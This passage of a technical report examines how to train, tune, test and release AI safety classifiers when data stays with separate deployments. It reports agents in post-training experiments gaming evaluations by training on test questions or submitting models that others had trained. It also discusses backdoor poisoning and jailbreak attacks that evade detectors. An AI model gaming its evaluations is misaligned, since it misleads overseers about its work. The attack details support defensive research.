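| Language model (Qwen3.5-27B) picks the settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Language model (Claude Opus 4.6) edits the code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Classical search with advice from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the best classical method still beat the agent that edited code, but with only three runs each, the difference of 0.0002 is far too small to separate them. The combined method has a clearer lead. Its classical search passes its current estimate of the most promising region to the language model, which proposes about 30% of the trials. A team with a well-defined list of settings can therefore use an ordinary search tool, perhaps with suggestions from a language model. An agent is more useful when the task also involves finding data or rewriting the training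 code.

In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave AI agents ten hours on one graphics processor to train a raw language model to do well on a chosen test. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' released versions. But on a test of choosing and filling in software commands, one agent's model scored 89%, compared with 67% for the developer's version. A safety classifier also has a narrow task with a measurable score, so this result may be more relevant than the average.

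Agents were much more capable by October 2026. In *RSI Arena* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues gave ten agents a raw 30-billion-parameter model, up to 1,000 hours of GPU time each and six days to turn it into a good assistant. All ten produced a working assistant. The best, trained by GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the raw model and NVIDIA's official version across 12 benchmarks. The larger budget makes it difficult to compare this result directly with the earlier one.

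Nobody had told these agents to consider safety. On a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, three of the finished models scored between 31.4 and 43.6, while the raw model scored 16.9. In a later round, the agents trained their models further on people's votes, and one model's score rose from 2.6 to 24.5. A team that asks an agent only to raise a classifier's detection rate should likewise expect more false alarms or delay.

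The agents also had to judge their own progress, using tests that ranged from 8 prompts to 1,400 questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, when its model had correctly answered 59 of the 60 questions in the agent's own test. People later ranked that model seventh of the ten. In the earlier experiment, some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had already trained. Two agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment found test questions in their training data and removed them. A team can't count on agents to do this, so it should keep the final test examples where the agent can't reach them.

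More computing power doesn't necessarily help. Huang and colleagues found no clear link between the processor time an agent used and people's ratings of its model. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports that about 90% of an agent's improvement on school mathematics came in the first half of its budget. On a harder test, 14 million extra tokens of agent work produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance. None of these experiments involved a safety classifier, but they suggest that better validation examples may be more useful than a longer search.

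### Whether searched models are easier to attack

Pang and colleagues found in 2021 that image models designed by automated search were often more vulnerable than models designed by people. They compared ten search methods with seven well-known manual designs. The searched models were usually slightly more accurate, but small changes to an image more often made them misclassify it. They also lost more accuracy when some of the training labels were wrong. On one dataset with 20% wrong labels, they lost 4 percentage points more than the manual designs.

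The way automated search evaluates candidates probably makes the networks it selects easier to attack. To save time, many search methods score networks long before training is complete, which favours networks that learn quickly. Such networks tend to respond smoothly to small changes in their input, and this helps an attacker work out which changes will fool them. Successive halving also favours fast learners, so it might have a similar effect, but this study did not test it on text classifiers.

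Pang and colleagues then changed one design found by automated search to use deeper cells and fewer shortcut connections. The success rate of the hardest image attack fell from 86.7% to 65.6%, and that of a backdoor attack fell from 99.9% to 84.2%. But the new design lost more accuracy when training labels were wrong.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, put resistance to backdoors into the search objective. Their method has four steps:

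1. Run an ordinary search for accurate settings.
2. Plant a very simple backdoor in increasing amounts of training data, and find the amount at which it works about half as well as it ever will. This is the resistance point.
3. Plant twice that amount and search again, now for settings that keep the model accurate and stop it learning the backdoor.
4. Measure the new resistance point.

The planted backdoor uses a pattern that covers 5% of the input. A real attacker would want a smaller trigger, which is harder for a model to learn, so real backdoors should need more poisoned data than this one. A search tool that accepts only one objective can maximise:

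α × accuracy − (1 − α) × backdoor success

A team that would give up 3 points of accuracy to reduce backdoor success by 100 points would set α to 100/103, or about 0.97.

Across four image tasks and one text task, the new settings raised the resistance point by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3 and reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 points. On the text task, the attacker needed about 39 poisoned examples instead of 10. The accuracy drop on that task is uncertain because it reflects only about two test examples. In a federated test on images, the share of clients that an attacker had to corrupt rose from 4% to 9%.

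In a small architecture search, the method also raised the resistance point by a factor of 6.9 and reduced accuracy by 0.9 points. This suggests that automated search can avoid producing vulnerable models if it scores them on resistance as well as accuracy. But an increase from 10 examples to 39 wouldn't stop a determined attacker. Much stronger protection also reduced accuracy far more, by almost 15 points on one image task where the resistance point rose about ninefold.

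The resistant settings also made the model worse at learning from rare examples. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from a training set, a model trained with the resistant settings recognised cats less accurately than one trained with ordinary settings. In a safety classifier, the rare examples may come from a new attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest collecting more balanced data or adding performance on rare classes as a third objective. The second option would need enough labelled examples of each rare attack to measure performance on it.

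## Searching for a model when the data cannot be pooled

An automated search trains many candidate models and scores each one. When the data stays with the clients, each candidate may need its own federated training run. The clients also have to score each candidate, and often only some clients are available. This makes the search slower than one on pooled data and its scores less reliable.

### The cost of 50 candidates

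FGLGuard's training run took 40 rounds and moved about 640 MB. Training 50 candidates in full would take 50 × 40 = 2,000 rounds and move 32 GB. Successive halving drops weak candidates early, for example on this schedule:

| Candidates still in the search | Extra rounds for each | Rounds used |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 250 |
| 25 | 5 | 125 |
| 12 | 10 | 120 |
| 6 | 20 | 120 |

The total is 615 rounds, or 31% of the full search, and the traffic falls to about 10 GB. Six finalists still get all 40 rounds. A group could run either search for FGLGuard, since each run took Yu and colleagues only a few minutes on an ordinary processor. But for a guard the size of Qwen3-8B, trained with LoRA adapters at 1.5 GB a round, 2,000 rounds would move 3 TB and 615 rounds about 0.9 TB, and every client would need a graphics processor throughout.

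Khodak, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, adapted successive halving to federated learning. Clients return a validation loss along with their weights, so scoring needs no extra round. The server drops candidates using only the latest round's scores, which may come from an unusually difficult set of clients. Including scores from earlier rounds made little difference in their tests.

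### Scores from a sample of clients

Suppose candidate A classifies 90% of examples correctly at nine deployments but only 40% at a tenth, which faces an unusual attack. Candidate B classifies 86% correctly at all ten. B is better on average, 86% to 85%. But if the server scores both candidates on three deployments chosen at random, there is a 70% chance that it will leave out the tenth deployment and choose A.

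*On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (Kuo, Thaker and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect on two image tasks and two text-prediction tasks, with between 100 and about 10,000 validation clients. The study used random search to choose among 16 combinations of five settings. Scoring on a small sample of clients instead of all of them raised the median error rate of the chosen model by up to 8% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and by up to 2% on the other tasks. Scoring on about 100 clients gave nearly the same results as scoring on all of them, although CIFAR-10 had only 100 clients in total.

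Scoring candidates on only a sample of clients did more harm when the clients' data differed, but these differences had no effect on the choice when every client scored every candidate. Ten companies that all score every candidate can therefore avoid sampling noise, but they may still have too few validation examples. In FGLGuard's main experiment, each client kept only 40 of its 400 Agent-SafetyBench episodes for validation.

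The worst results came from biased participation, in which Kuo and colleagues made clients more likely to score a model if it worked well for them. On CIFAR-10, the chosen model's error rate reached 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Some candidates made no mistakes on a few clients' data but did badly overall. A safety classifier could easily do the same, because one that labels everything safe gets a perfect score at a deployment with no unsafe examples.

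### Every score uses privacy budget

A score calculated from private data can reveal something about that data, so releasing it uses up some of the privacy budget, ε. Even the setting that the search selects can leak information. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, tuned a simple classifier on 40 data points and then added eight outliers. The best value of one setting changed so much that an observer could have told from it whether the outliers were present.

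Kuo and colleagues protected whole clients by adding random noise to each candidate's average accuracy. The scale of the noise was:

M / (ε × n)

M is the number of scores released, and n is the number of clients averaged in each score. One client can change a score by at most 1/n, and the M scores share the privacy budget. The table shows the noise for 16 candidates at ε = 1.

| Clients behind each score | Noise scale, in percentage points of accuracy |
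|---|---|
| 4 | 400 |
| 100 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 |

Four companies would learn nothing from such scores. In the experiments, when ε was 1 and fewer than 1% of clients scored the settings, random search did about as well as picking settings without any scores. With ε = 0.1, it often failed on CIFAR-10 even when all 100 clients took part.

Noise also changed which search method was best. Without it, the best method on every dataset was either Hyperband or BOHB, which combines Hyperband with Bayesian optimisation. With 1% of clients scoring and a very loose ε of 100, the method that had been best on each dataset became the worst, and random search did better. Hyperband and BOHB make many early comparisons, which all draw on the same privacy budget. The halving schedule above has the same drawback, since it would release 93 scores instead of 50, and by the formula each would need almost twice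 as much noise.

Papernot and Steinke found a much cheaper way to choose among private training runs. If each run is ε-private, a fixed number of runs, m, can cost as much as mε, even if the team releases only the best result. Their method makes the number of runs random:

1. Draw the number of runs from a suitable probability distribution.
2. For each run, pick a candidate at random, then train and score it privately.
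3. Release only the best model and its settings.

When δ = 0, the total privacy loss is 2ε or 3ε no matter how many runs take place, depending on the distribution used to draw the number of runs. The 3ε result comes from earlier work that the paper extends. With ε = 0.1 per run, the loss would be 0.2 or 0.3 if the number of runs is random and averages 50, but could reach 5 if it is fixed at 50. The search may be very short, though. When the average is 50, the chance of stopping after one run is about 18% for the 2ε version and 2% for the 3ε version.

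The guarantee doesn't cover methods such as Bayesian optimisation, which use earlier scores to choose the next candidate. In *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, Koskela and Kulkarni (2023) reduced the privacy loss and the computation by tuning on a random part of the data and extrapolating the best settings to the rest.

Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi (2025), in *DP-Hype*, point out that these savings require the losing runs to stay hidden. An ordinary federated search breaks this more basic condition, because the server sees every candidate's score and clients receive the candidates to train them. The privacy losses from the runs therefore add up again.

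### Tuning on public data

A project can avoid most of these problems by searching on public data. Kuo and colleagues ran the whole random search on a public dataset, then trained once on the clients' data with the settings that had performed best. The search used no privacy budget and involved no clients.

Tuning settings on a different dataset was competitive with tuning on the clients' own data when the two tasks were similar. Settings transferred well between photographs and handwritten characters, for example, although a model trained on one would be useless for the other. When the tasks were a poor match, the transferred settings could be worse than settings picked at random. But when a lot of noise was added for privacy, even settings tuned on text prediction worked better for handwritten characters than settings chosen from the noisy client scores.

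Ribeiro, Moreira and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Hyperparameter Optimization for Federated Learning on Non-IID Cancer Images*, also tuned hyperparameters centrally, using Bayesian optimisation on images of ovarian and colorectal cancer. They then used the best settings for federated training on non-IID data and reported competitive performance.

For safety classifiers, public collections of labelled attacks could play the same role. OpenAI found that models trained on public data did badly on its traffic, but a good learning rate may transfer even where the trained weights don't. A threshold is less likely to transfer, since the false positive rate depends on the traffic. A small group could use public data to reduce 50 candidates to five, then compare those five in full federated runs with every deployment scoring them. That would take 200 federated rounds instead of 2,000.

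### Letting each client tune alone

Clients can also test the candidates on their own data and share only the results. *FLoRA* (2021), which has nothing to do with LoRA adapters, uses such results to choose settings for a single federated training run. In DP-Hype, clients vote:

1. Each client trains a model alone with every candidate setting and votes for its best k.
2. It adds a little noise to its votes.
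3. Secure aggregation shows the server only the noisy totals, and the server chooses the setting with the most votes.

The privacy loss depends on k and not on the number of candidates, because replacing one client's data can change at most 2k entries in the totals. Liebenow and colleagues tested 100 candidates with k = 5 and 50 to 250 clients, on handwritten digits, photographs and census records. When the clients had similar data, the chosen setting was usually close to the best one, even with ε below 1. Results on photographs were worse when the clients' data differed greatly. With 50 clients, each sent and received about 64 KB in the vote, far less than uploading FGLGuard once.

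Voting still needs many clients. At ε = 1, the noise in each total has a standard deviation of about 12.5 votes. (The paper calls this figure a variance, but its formulas give ε = 1 only if it is a standard deviation.) With one vote per client, the standard deviation would fall to about 5.6, still more than the four votes that four companies could cast.

Local tests can also miss the best setting for joint training. A client that trains alone can't tell how strong the FedProx penalty should be, because that penalty keeps clients' models from drifting apart. A deployment with only safe examples would have little basis for voting on settings.

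### Training one model with many settings

FedEx, the method that Khodak and colleagues introduced, tunes settings while it trains a single shared model. It borrows the idea from architecture search, where many candidate networks share one set of weights. FedEx starts with a list of settings for the clients' local training, such as learning rates, and gives each an equal probability. Every round then has four steps:

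1. The server sends out the shared model and the current probabilities.
2. Each client draws one setting at random, trains with it and measures the loss on its validation data.
3. The server averages all the clients' weights into one model, whichever settings they used.
4. The server raises the probability of settings with low losses and lowers that of the others.

For setting j, the last step is:

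new pⱼ ∝ pⱼ × exp(−η gⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the setting's probability and η controls how quickly the probabilities change. To get gⱼ, the server takes the losses of the clients that drew setting j, subtracts a baseline from each, and adds up the results, weighted by each client's share of the validation data. It then divides by pⱼ to compensate for settings that few clients draw. Suppose two settings each have a probability of 0.5, and two clients with equal amounts of validation data try one each. Their losses are 0.4 and 0.6, and the baseline is 0.5. Then g is −0.1 for the first setting and 0.1 for the second. With η = 2, their probabilities become about 0.6 and 0.4.

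The first client may have had easier data. Random draws even out such differences over many rounds, but four clients over 40 rounds make only 160 draws, so each setting on a long list would get little testing.

FedEx doesn't tune the server's settings or its own, such as η, so these still have to be chosen by an ordinary search. All candidates also have to work with the same set of weights, so FedEx can't directly compare an 86-million-parameter classifier with a 304-million-parameter one. The table shows test error for the shared model.

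| Search method | Shakespeare text, non-IID | Handwritten characters, non-IID | Photographs, evenly divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 64.4% | 23.0% | 30.5% |
| Random search with FedEx | 57.7% | 22.3% | 34.8% |
| Successive halving | 46.8% | 20.3% | 21.6% |
| Successive halving with FedEx | 45.2% | 19.4% | 20.8% |

Successive halving made far more difference than FedEx. On the Shakespeare task, random search could fully train about five candidates in 4,000 rounds, while successive halving started with 27. Adding FedEx to successive halving improved all three results in the table, but by less than the variation between repeated runs. Early stopping did much better here than in Kuo and colleagues' noisy tests, probably in part because Khodak and colleagues added no privacy noise.

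### Searching for the network itself

*Towards Non-I.I.D. and Invisible Data with FedNAS* (He, Annavaram and Avestimehr, 2020) applies federated averaging to a network's design. The search uses the same kind of mixed network as DARTS. Each client uses its own data to train both the network's ordinary weights and the weights of its possible operations, then sends both sets to the server. The server averages each set in proportion to each client's amount of data and returns the results for the next round. After 50 rounds, the clients train the resulting design with an ordinary federated method.

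On CIFAR-10, divided unevenly among 16 clients, the design that FedNAS found was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than DenseNet, a manual design trained with FedAvg. It also had 1.9 million parameters instead of 20 million. But the DenseNet clients made 20 passes through their data in each round, compared with five during the FedNAS search, and the extra passes may have caused more client drift. The experiments also didn't include a small manual design, so the search may not account for all of the improvement.

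Xu, Zhao and Bian (2020), in *Federated Neural Architecture Search*, cut the resources clients needed by up to 200 times compared with a straightforward federated search. They trained candidates in parallel on different subsets of clients, dropped weak candidates early and varied the number of rounds. However, scoring candidates on different clients can bring back the sampling noise described above.

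*DeepFedNAS* (2026) trains a supernet, a large network that contains many smaller ones, for internet-connected devices with different hardware capabilities. *FEAST* (2026) also trains a shared space of models for clients with different hardware resources. This approach could suit a guard that has to run on both phones and servers.

### No published test on a safety classifier

No published study appears to have searched over models or training settings for a safety classifier without pooling the data. Yu and colleagues list one set of training settings for FGLGuard and report no automated search for them.

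The server chose the threshold automatically. Each client scored its own validation episodes and sent the scores and labels to the server, which picked the threshold that caught the most unsafe episodes within a limit on false positives. This needs no extra training. However, the clients added no noise to the scores and labels, so the server could see how common unsafe episodes were at each client.

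Searches on central data are easier to find. *GRAID* (2025) used Bayesian optimisation with early stopping to tune two language models that detect harmful content, and Abdulkadir searched over guardrail settings. The table shows the extent of the evidence for each part of a federated search.

| Part of the search | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|
| Tuning on central data | Harmful-content classifiers and chatbot guardrails |
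| Choosing a threshold from clients' scores | FGLGuard, with simulated clients |
| Transferring settings from other data | Photographs, handwriting, text prediction and cancer images |
| Private voting | Digits, photographs and census records |
| Sharing one model between settings (FedEx) | Shakespeare text, handwriting and photographs |
| Federated architecture search (FedNAS) | Photographs |

The evidence for the last four parts therefore comes entirely from other tasks, and most of those experiments judged candidates by overall accuracy or average loss. If 1% of traffic is unsafe, a classifier that labels everything safe is 99% accurate. A search for a safety classifier would have to compare candidates' false negative rates at a fixed false positive rate, using the few unsafe examples that each deployment has. It is unknown how reliably any of these methods would choose a model under those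 conditions.

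## Testing and releasing an update when nobody sees all the data

Before a newly trained classifier replaces the current one, someone has to check that it catches more attacks without blocking too many harmless requests. The best examples for this check are in the same private logs as the training data. In federated evaluation, the server sends the new classifier to the clients. Each client tests it on labelled examples held out of training and returns only a summary of the results.

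### What the clients send back

The simplest summary a client can send has four counts: unsafe examples caught, unsafe examples missed, safe examples flagged and safe examples passed. The server adds up the clients' counts and calculates the error rates. Flower's *Federated LLM Guardrails Benchmarking*, a demonstration app for its federated learning software, works this way with clients for health care, finance and law. By default, each client has only 20 test prompts and the guardrails are simple text patterns, so the app shows how to exchange results but not how well any guardrail performs.

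The four counts describe a single threshold, but to choose a threshold, the server needs the error rates at a range of them. In *DPAUC* (2022), clients send noisy versions of the four counts for every threshold on a list. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (Cormode and Markov, 2022) uses histograms instead. Each client counts how many of its safe and unsafe examples fall into each range of scores, and the totals are the same as for pooled data, however unevenly the examples are spread across clients.

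Xu and Cormode (2025), in *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves*, used secure aggregation to add up clients' histograms of scores, then estimated the ROC curve from the totals. This curve plots the share of unsafe content caught against the false positive rate. With about 100 points, the area between the estimated and true curves was often close to 0.001, and each client sent less than 1 MB. But if a team allows only 0.1% false positives, it uses a strip of the plot only 0.001 wide, where even that small an area could mean a large error. The team's histograms would need very narrow ranges among the high scores.

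Even these summaries reveal information, since the number of unsafe examples shows how often a deployment comes under attack. Cormode and Markov also point out that learning whether a prediction was right can reveal a private label. Secure aggregation and differential privacy can protect the counts too. If differential privacy protects single messages at ε = 1, the noise in each total has a standard deviation of about 1.4 examples. That hardly affects a false positive rate measured on 9,900 safe examples, but it adds about 14 percentage points of uncertainty to a miss rate measured on ten unsafe ones.

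Federated evaluation can't correct wrong labels. Suppose clients have 100 attacks in their test data, and their AI judge has labelled 30 disguised ones as safe. The current classifier catches the other 70, and the candidate catches all 100. According to the labels, neither version misses anything and the candidate has 30 extra false positives, so the test would reject the better classifier. To prevent this, someone has to read the examples where the two versions disagree.

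### Setting the threshold

Yu and colleagues set FGLGuard's threshold with this rule:

τ* = argmax Recall(τ; V), subject to FPR(τ; V) ≤ ρ

V is the set of scores and labels from all the clients' validation episodes, recall is the share of unsafe episodes caught, and ρ is the highest false positive rate allowed. Yu and colleagues used a ρ of 10% in most tests and 5% for harmless tasks. If several thresholds have the same recall, the rule selects the one with the fewest false positives.

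The false-positive limit always holds on the validation set V, but later traffic may exceed it. In the main Agent-SafetyBench experiment, V had 160 episodes, about 88 of them safe, so the rule allowed eight false positives. A 10% rate measured on 88 episodes has a standard error of about three percentage points. Dividing AgentDojo the same way would leave each client with about five validation episodes, which may be why the guards trained by single clients performed so erratically in the live test.

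Larger samples still leave noticeable uncertainty. In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), a study of detecting hidden marks in AI output, researchers set a threshold for 5% false positives on 200 random examples, then measured the actual rate on the other 800. Over 20 attempts, that rate ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%.

Calibrating on the wrong kind of text can do more damage. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that use a chatbot's internal signals to spot jailbreaks. They set thresholds for 5% false positives on curated instructions, then tested the detectors on real users' prompts. One detector, MTK, wrongly flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of those prompts, depending on the chatbot. When they set its threshold on other real prompts, the rate was 3.2% to 5.4%. A public dataset is therefore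 a poor substitute for a deployment's own harmless traffic for setting thresholds.

A new model also needs a new threshold. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that gave 2% false alarms differed more than threefold across the models.

### One threshold for everyone or one per site

Suppose two sites share a classifier and a threshold, with a false positive limit of 2%.

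| | Safe prompts | False positives | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| Site B | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Both | 10,000 | 145 | 1.45% |

The pooled rate meets the limit, although site B blocks one in ten harmless prompts. If the sites use secure aggregation, the server receives only the bottom row and can't detect the problem.

With separate thresholds, site B would raise its own until it flagged at most 20 of the 1,000 prompts, and would miss more attacks. Site A could lower its threshold, use its full allowance of 180 false positives and catch more. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) strongly supports setting thresholds separately. The detector's scores remained somewhat useful on new kinds of text, but a threshold fixed across domains and meant to catch 95% of violations gave false positive rates as high as 77%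 to 94%, so the researchers reset it for each domain.

The disadvantage is that each site has less data for choosing its threshold. A site with no known attacks can still set one, because Yu and colleagues' rule picks the lowest threshold that keeps false positives within the limit. This controls false alarms, but the site can't tell how many attacks it will catch. Unnoticed attacks in the traffic assumed to be safe would also push the threshold up, which matters most when the limit is very strict. A small site could start with the shared threshold and switch to its own once it has enough examples.

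### How much data a low error rate needs

Suppose a classifier flags none of n safe examples. If its true false positive rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the team needs enough examples to reduce that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For p = 0.1%, n is 2,995, and 3 / p is a good approximation. If the classifier makes any mistakes, the team needs more examples to support the same claim, about 4,700 for one false positive.

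The calculation for missed attacks is the same, except that the examples have to be unsafe. The last column below shows how long the deployment described earlier would take to collect them. It receives 50,000 prompts a month, including eight or nine hateful threats.

| Error rate below | Examples needed, with no errors | Time to collect that many hateful threats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 to 4 months |
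| 5% | 59 | 7 months |
| 1% | 299 | 3 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29 years |

Ten such deployments could together collect 299 threats in three or four months. The result would describe the classifier's average performance across them, so it could still do much worse at one site. The deployments also have to find the threats without relying on the current classifier, or the measured miss rate will be too low.

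False positives are far easier to measure. Since almost all traffic is safe, moderators can review only the flagged prompts and treat nearly everything else as correctly passed. The deployment above receives 3,000 prompts in about two days. A deployment with 500 prompts a month would need six months to receive that many, and one month without false positives would only support a claim that its false positive rate is below 0.6%.

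These figures assume that future traffic resembles the test examples. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a case where this assumption failed. A guardrail that compares texts for similarity raised no false alarms on 192 replies from each of two models, which would support a false-alarm rate below about 1.5%. When the researchers changed the request templates and source formats, the guardrail wrongly flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's.

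### From candidate to full release

A cautious release could follow six steps:

1. Run a fixed set of regression tests.
2. Test the candidate on fresh attacks that no client used for training.
3. Have each site check the candidate on its own data.
4. Run the candidate silently beside the old classifier.
5. Release it to a few sites, or to a small share of traffic, and then expand.
6. Keep the old version ready for a rollback.

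Regression tests check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. The three public datasets that Artificial Analysis used could serve as a common test, since every client can run them. They include 5,083 real chatbot prompts, about 7% of them toxic, and 250 harmless prompts written with alarming words. StackOne's Adaptive Defender also has to pass a test on a fixed set of harmless examples. Results should be reported by type of attack, because averages can hide an almost complete failure on one type. With false positives limited to 5%, MTK caught 74% of attacks on average on one chatbot. It caught only 0.2% of SAA attacks, which add a specially chosen suffix to a request, even though its AUROC for SAA was 0.918.

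In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested a release rule on attacks withheld from the initial training. They added small models to reverse Llama Guard 3's verdicts when those were likely to be wrong, and updated these models when a new kind of harm appeared. The rule allowed an update to lower recall, or raise the share of harmless content blocked, by at most five percentage points. Of 100 simulated episodes, 79 produced an acceptable update within four attempts.

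The rule used only 300 held-out examples, so the measured recall had a standard error of three to seven points. With a standard error of five points, an update that truly lowered recall by ten points would pass about 16% of the time. In one difficult case, Sandoval and Topcu retrained Llama Guard 3 itself, which raised its recall by 6.3 points. But in four of five training runs, it blocked too much harmless content until they also retrained the attached models.

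A federated project has to decide which data each site should hold back for testing. If only one site has seen an attack, and it has ten examples, those are too few for both good training data and a reliable test. Sites could test each candidate update on their newest attacks, then use those attacks to train the next version.

In the site checks, each client can compare the candidate with the current classifier and refuse the update if the candidate does worse. Flower's demonstration includes the basic exchange of results, but no published study appears to have tested letting sites refuse updates to a federated safety classifier. If 20 sites each have a 5% risk of rejecting a good update by mistake, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A site that refuses an update should therefore keep the old version while the release continues elsewhere.

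In silent running, often called shadow mode, the candidate scores live traffic but can't block anything. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports how this helped with a monitor for an AI agent. On its first silent run, the monitor wrongly flagged star ratings that about ten content sources repeated for good reason. The developers fixed it the same day, and it raised no alarms in the next 26 days. (If each day counts as one test, that record is still compatible with a false alarm every nine or ten days. It also gives no evidence that the monitor would catch a real problem.)

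Silent running also reduces labelling, because moderators can compare the false positive rates of the two versions by reading only the prompts on which the versions disagree. Suppose that, among 10,000 safe prompts, the candidate flags 60 that the old classifier passes, and the old classifier flags 20 that the candidate passes. The candidate's false positive rate is then 0.4 percentage points higher. Reading only the disagreements won't reveal attacks that both versions miss. At a deployment with zero data retention, moderators would have no stored prompts to read, and the software could only count the disagreements.

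The documented examples of staged release come from other kinds of software. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) recommends starting a new model on part of the traffic and expanding if the early results are good. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes a system that chooses between outside service providers. After a silent phase, its developers switched it on for one operation in one region, with traffic caps and kill switches. AI companies may well release their guards in stages too, but not publish the details.

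*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises teams to test their rollback before a full release. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) gives a working example, a company's AI gateway that keeps the last good policy if a new one fails to load. For a safety classifier, each site should store its old threshold with the old weights so that it can restore both. A rollback also reopens any gap the update had closed, so the site may need extra human review until the gap is closed again.

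Monitoring after release can catch large changes without labels. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compared the distribution of recent scores with an earlier one and detected 87% of simulated changes. However, false alarms became 5.4 times as common on mixed traffic unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic. Rare attacks are likely to go unnoticed. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor detected all ten of their simulated attack campaigns, but typically only once the campaign made up 11.5% of traffic, a far larger share than the rare harms in OpenAI's sample.

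### The same blind spot everywhere

If ten sites use the same classifier and threshold, an attack that gets past one will probably get past all of them. Suppose each classifier has a 20% chance of missing a particular new attack. The table compares one classifier shared by all ten sites with ten classifiers whose mistakes are independent.

| | One shared classifier | Ten independent classifiers |
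|---|---|---|
| Average number of sites exposed | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one site is exposed | 20% | 89% |
| Chance that all ten are exposed | 20% | 1 in 10 million |

Sharing a classifier makes a failure at every site much more likely, but it makes an attacker less likely to find any weak site. Which matters more depends on the harm. If an attacker needs only one chatbot to give dangerous instructions, a shared classifier is safer, because ten different ones would give the attacker ten chances. If the danger is that the same attack hijacks agents at every bank at once, independent classifiers are safer. Classifiers often make the same mistakes, though, so separate ones would protect less against a failure at every site than the table suggests.

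A shared classifier also gives attackers more reason to look for a blind spot, and every client has a copy that could leak. An attacker who has the weights can test millions of variations of an attack without sending any requests to a live service.

The main benefit of sharing is speed. If two sites are exposed on average, a shared fix that takes one day, as with Sangfor's automated pipeline, leaves two site-days of exposure after discovery, while separate manual fixes that take two weeks leave 28. Running the shared fix silently for two days first would raise its total to six site-days, still far fewer than 28.

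But a hurried fix can create new gaps everywhere it is installed. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of reference examples. Tehabsim and colleagues added examples resembling SAA to that bank. On one chatbot, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven attack types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On another, the same change reduced detection of SAA and cut the average for the other eleven from 47.2% to 9.5%. An emergency update still needs a regression test for each type of attack, even if the team shortens the other steps.

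Sites can reduce the shared risk by running a different, local classifier beside the shared one. Leong used an automated attack to create 49 harmful prompts that one classifier scored as safe. Llama Guard, which the attack hadn't targeted, flagged 37 of them. In a separate test on two related classifiers, an attacker who knew about both got 11 of 20 prompts past both.

The second check can be very simple. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, a check for improbable wording caught every SAA prompt on three of four chatbots, including one where MTK caught almost none and another where it caught 11%. It would be a poor replacement for MTK, since it caught at most 25% of attacks on average. Each extra check adds false positives, so a site would need to set the thresholds together.

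### Who can audit an update

No single party can check everything about a federated update.

| Auditor | Can check | Can't check |
|---|---|---|
| A client | Its own labels, and the candidate's results on its own traffic | Other clients' labels and data |
| The server's operator | Test totals, version history and, without secure aggregation, each client's updates | Whether the labels behind an update are right |
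| An outside tester | How the finished classifier handles any example the tester can write | A blind spot whose trigger the tester doesn't think of |
| An auditor with access to the sites | A sample of each site's labels | Whether the site really trained on the data it shows |

An outside tester can find serious faults without any training data. Sadhu and colleagues tested guards that check whether a text breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may store personal data. When they deleted, shuffled or replaced the rules but left the cases unchanged, every guard's accuracy stayed the same. Some of these guards can't read custom rules, but Latent Policy Guard can. It identified the right clause at least 91% of the time, yet its verdicts barely changed when the researchers swapped in a clause that permitted the conduct.

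The value of such a test depends on its examples. Sadhu and colleagues also found that a simple word-counting model could solve four of seven public compliance benchmarks without using the rules. An auditor who relied on those four could approve a guard that ignores the policy it is supposed to enforce.

Clients' own test results are weaker evidence, because a client can make them up. Xu and Cormode leave this problem to future work and suggest zero-knowledge proofs, like those described earlier for model updates, to limit how far one client can shift the totals. The server could also add public examples with known answers to every client's test, but a dishonest client might recognise them and answer only those correctly.

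A reliable record would help an auditor trace a fault. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* logs every policy change in the same operation that makes it, and the software only adds to the log. In the same way, a federated project could record which clients joined each round, which tests the candidate passed, what threshold each site chose and who approved the release. Each client could also record a cryptographic hash of its training file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor who later visits the site could then confirm that the file is the original, unless the site's data rules have required it to delete the file.

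## Sharing fingerprints, examples or rules instead of model updates

A deployment that finds a new attack can warn others without training a shared model, by sending them a fingerprint of the attack, a redacted example or a rule that blocks it. This suits cases where only one deployment has encountered the attack, which federated training handles worst because averaging dilutes that deployment's update. But the warning still reveals something about the log it came from.

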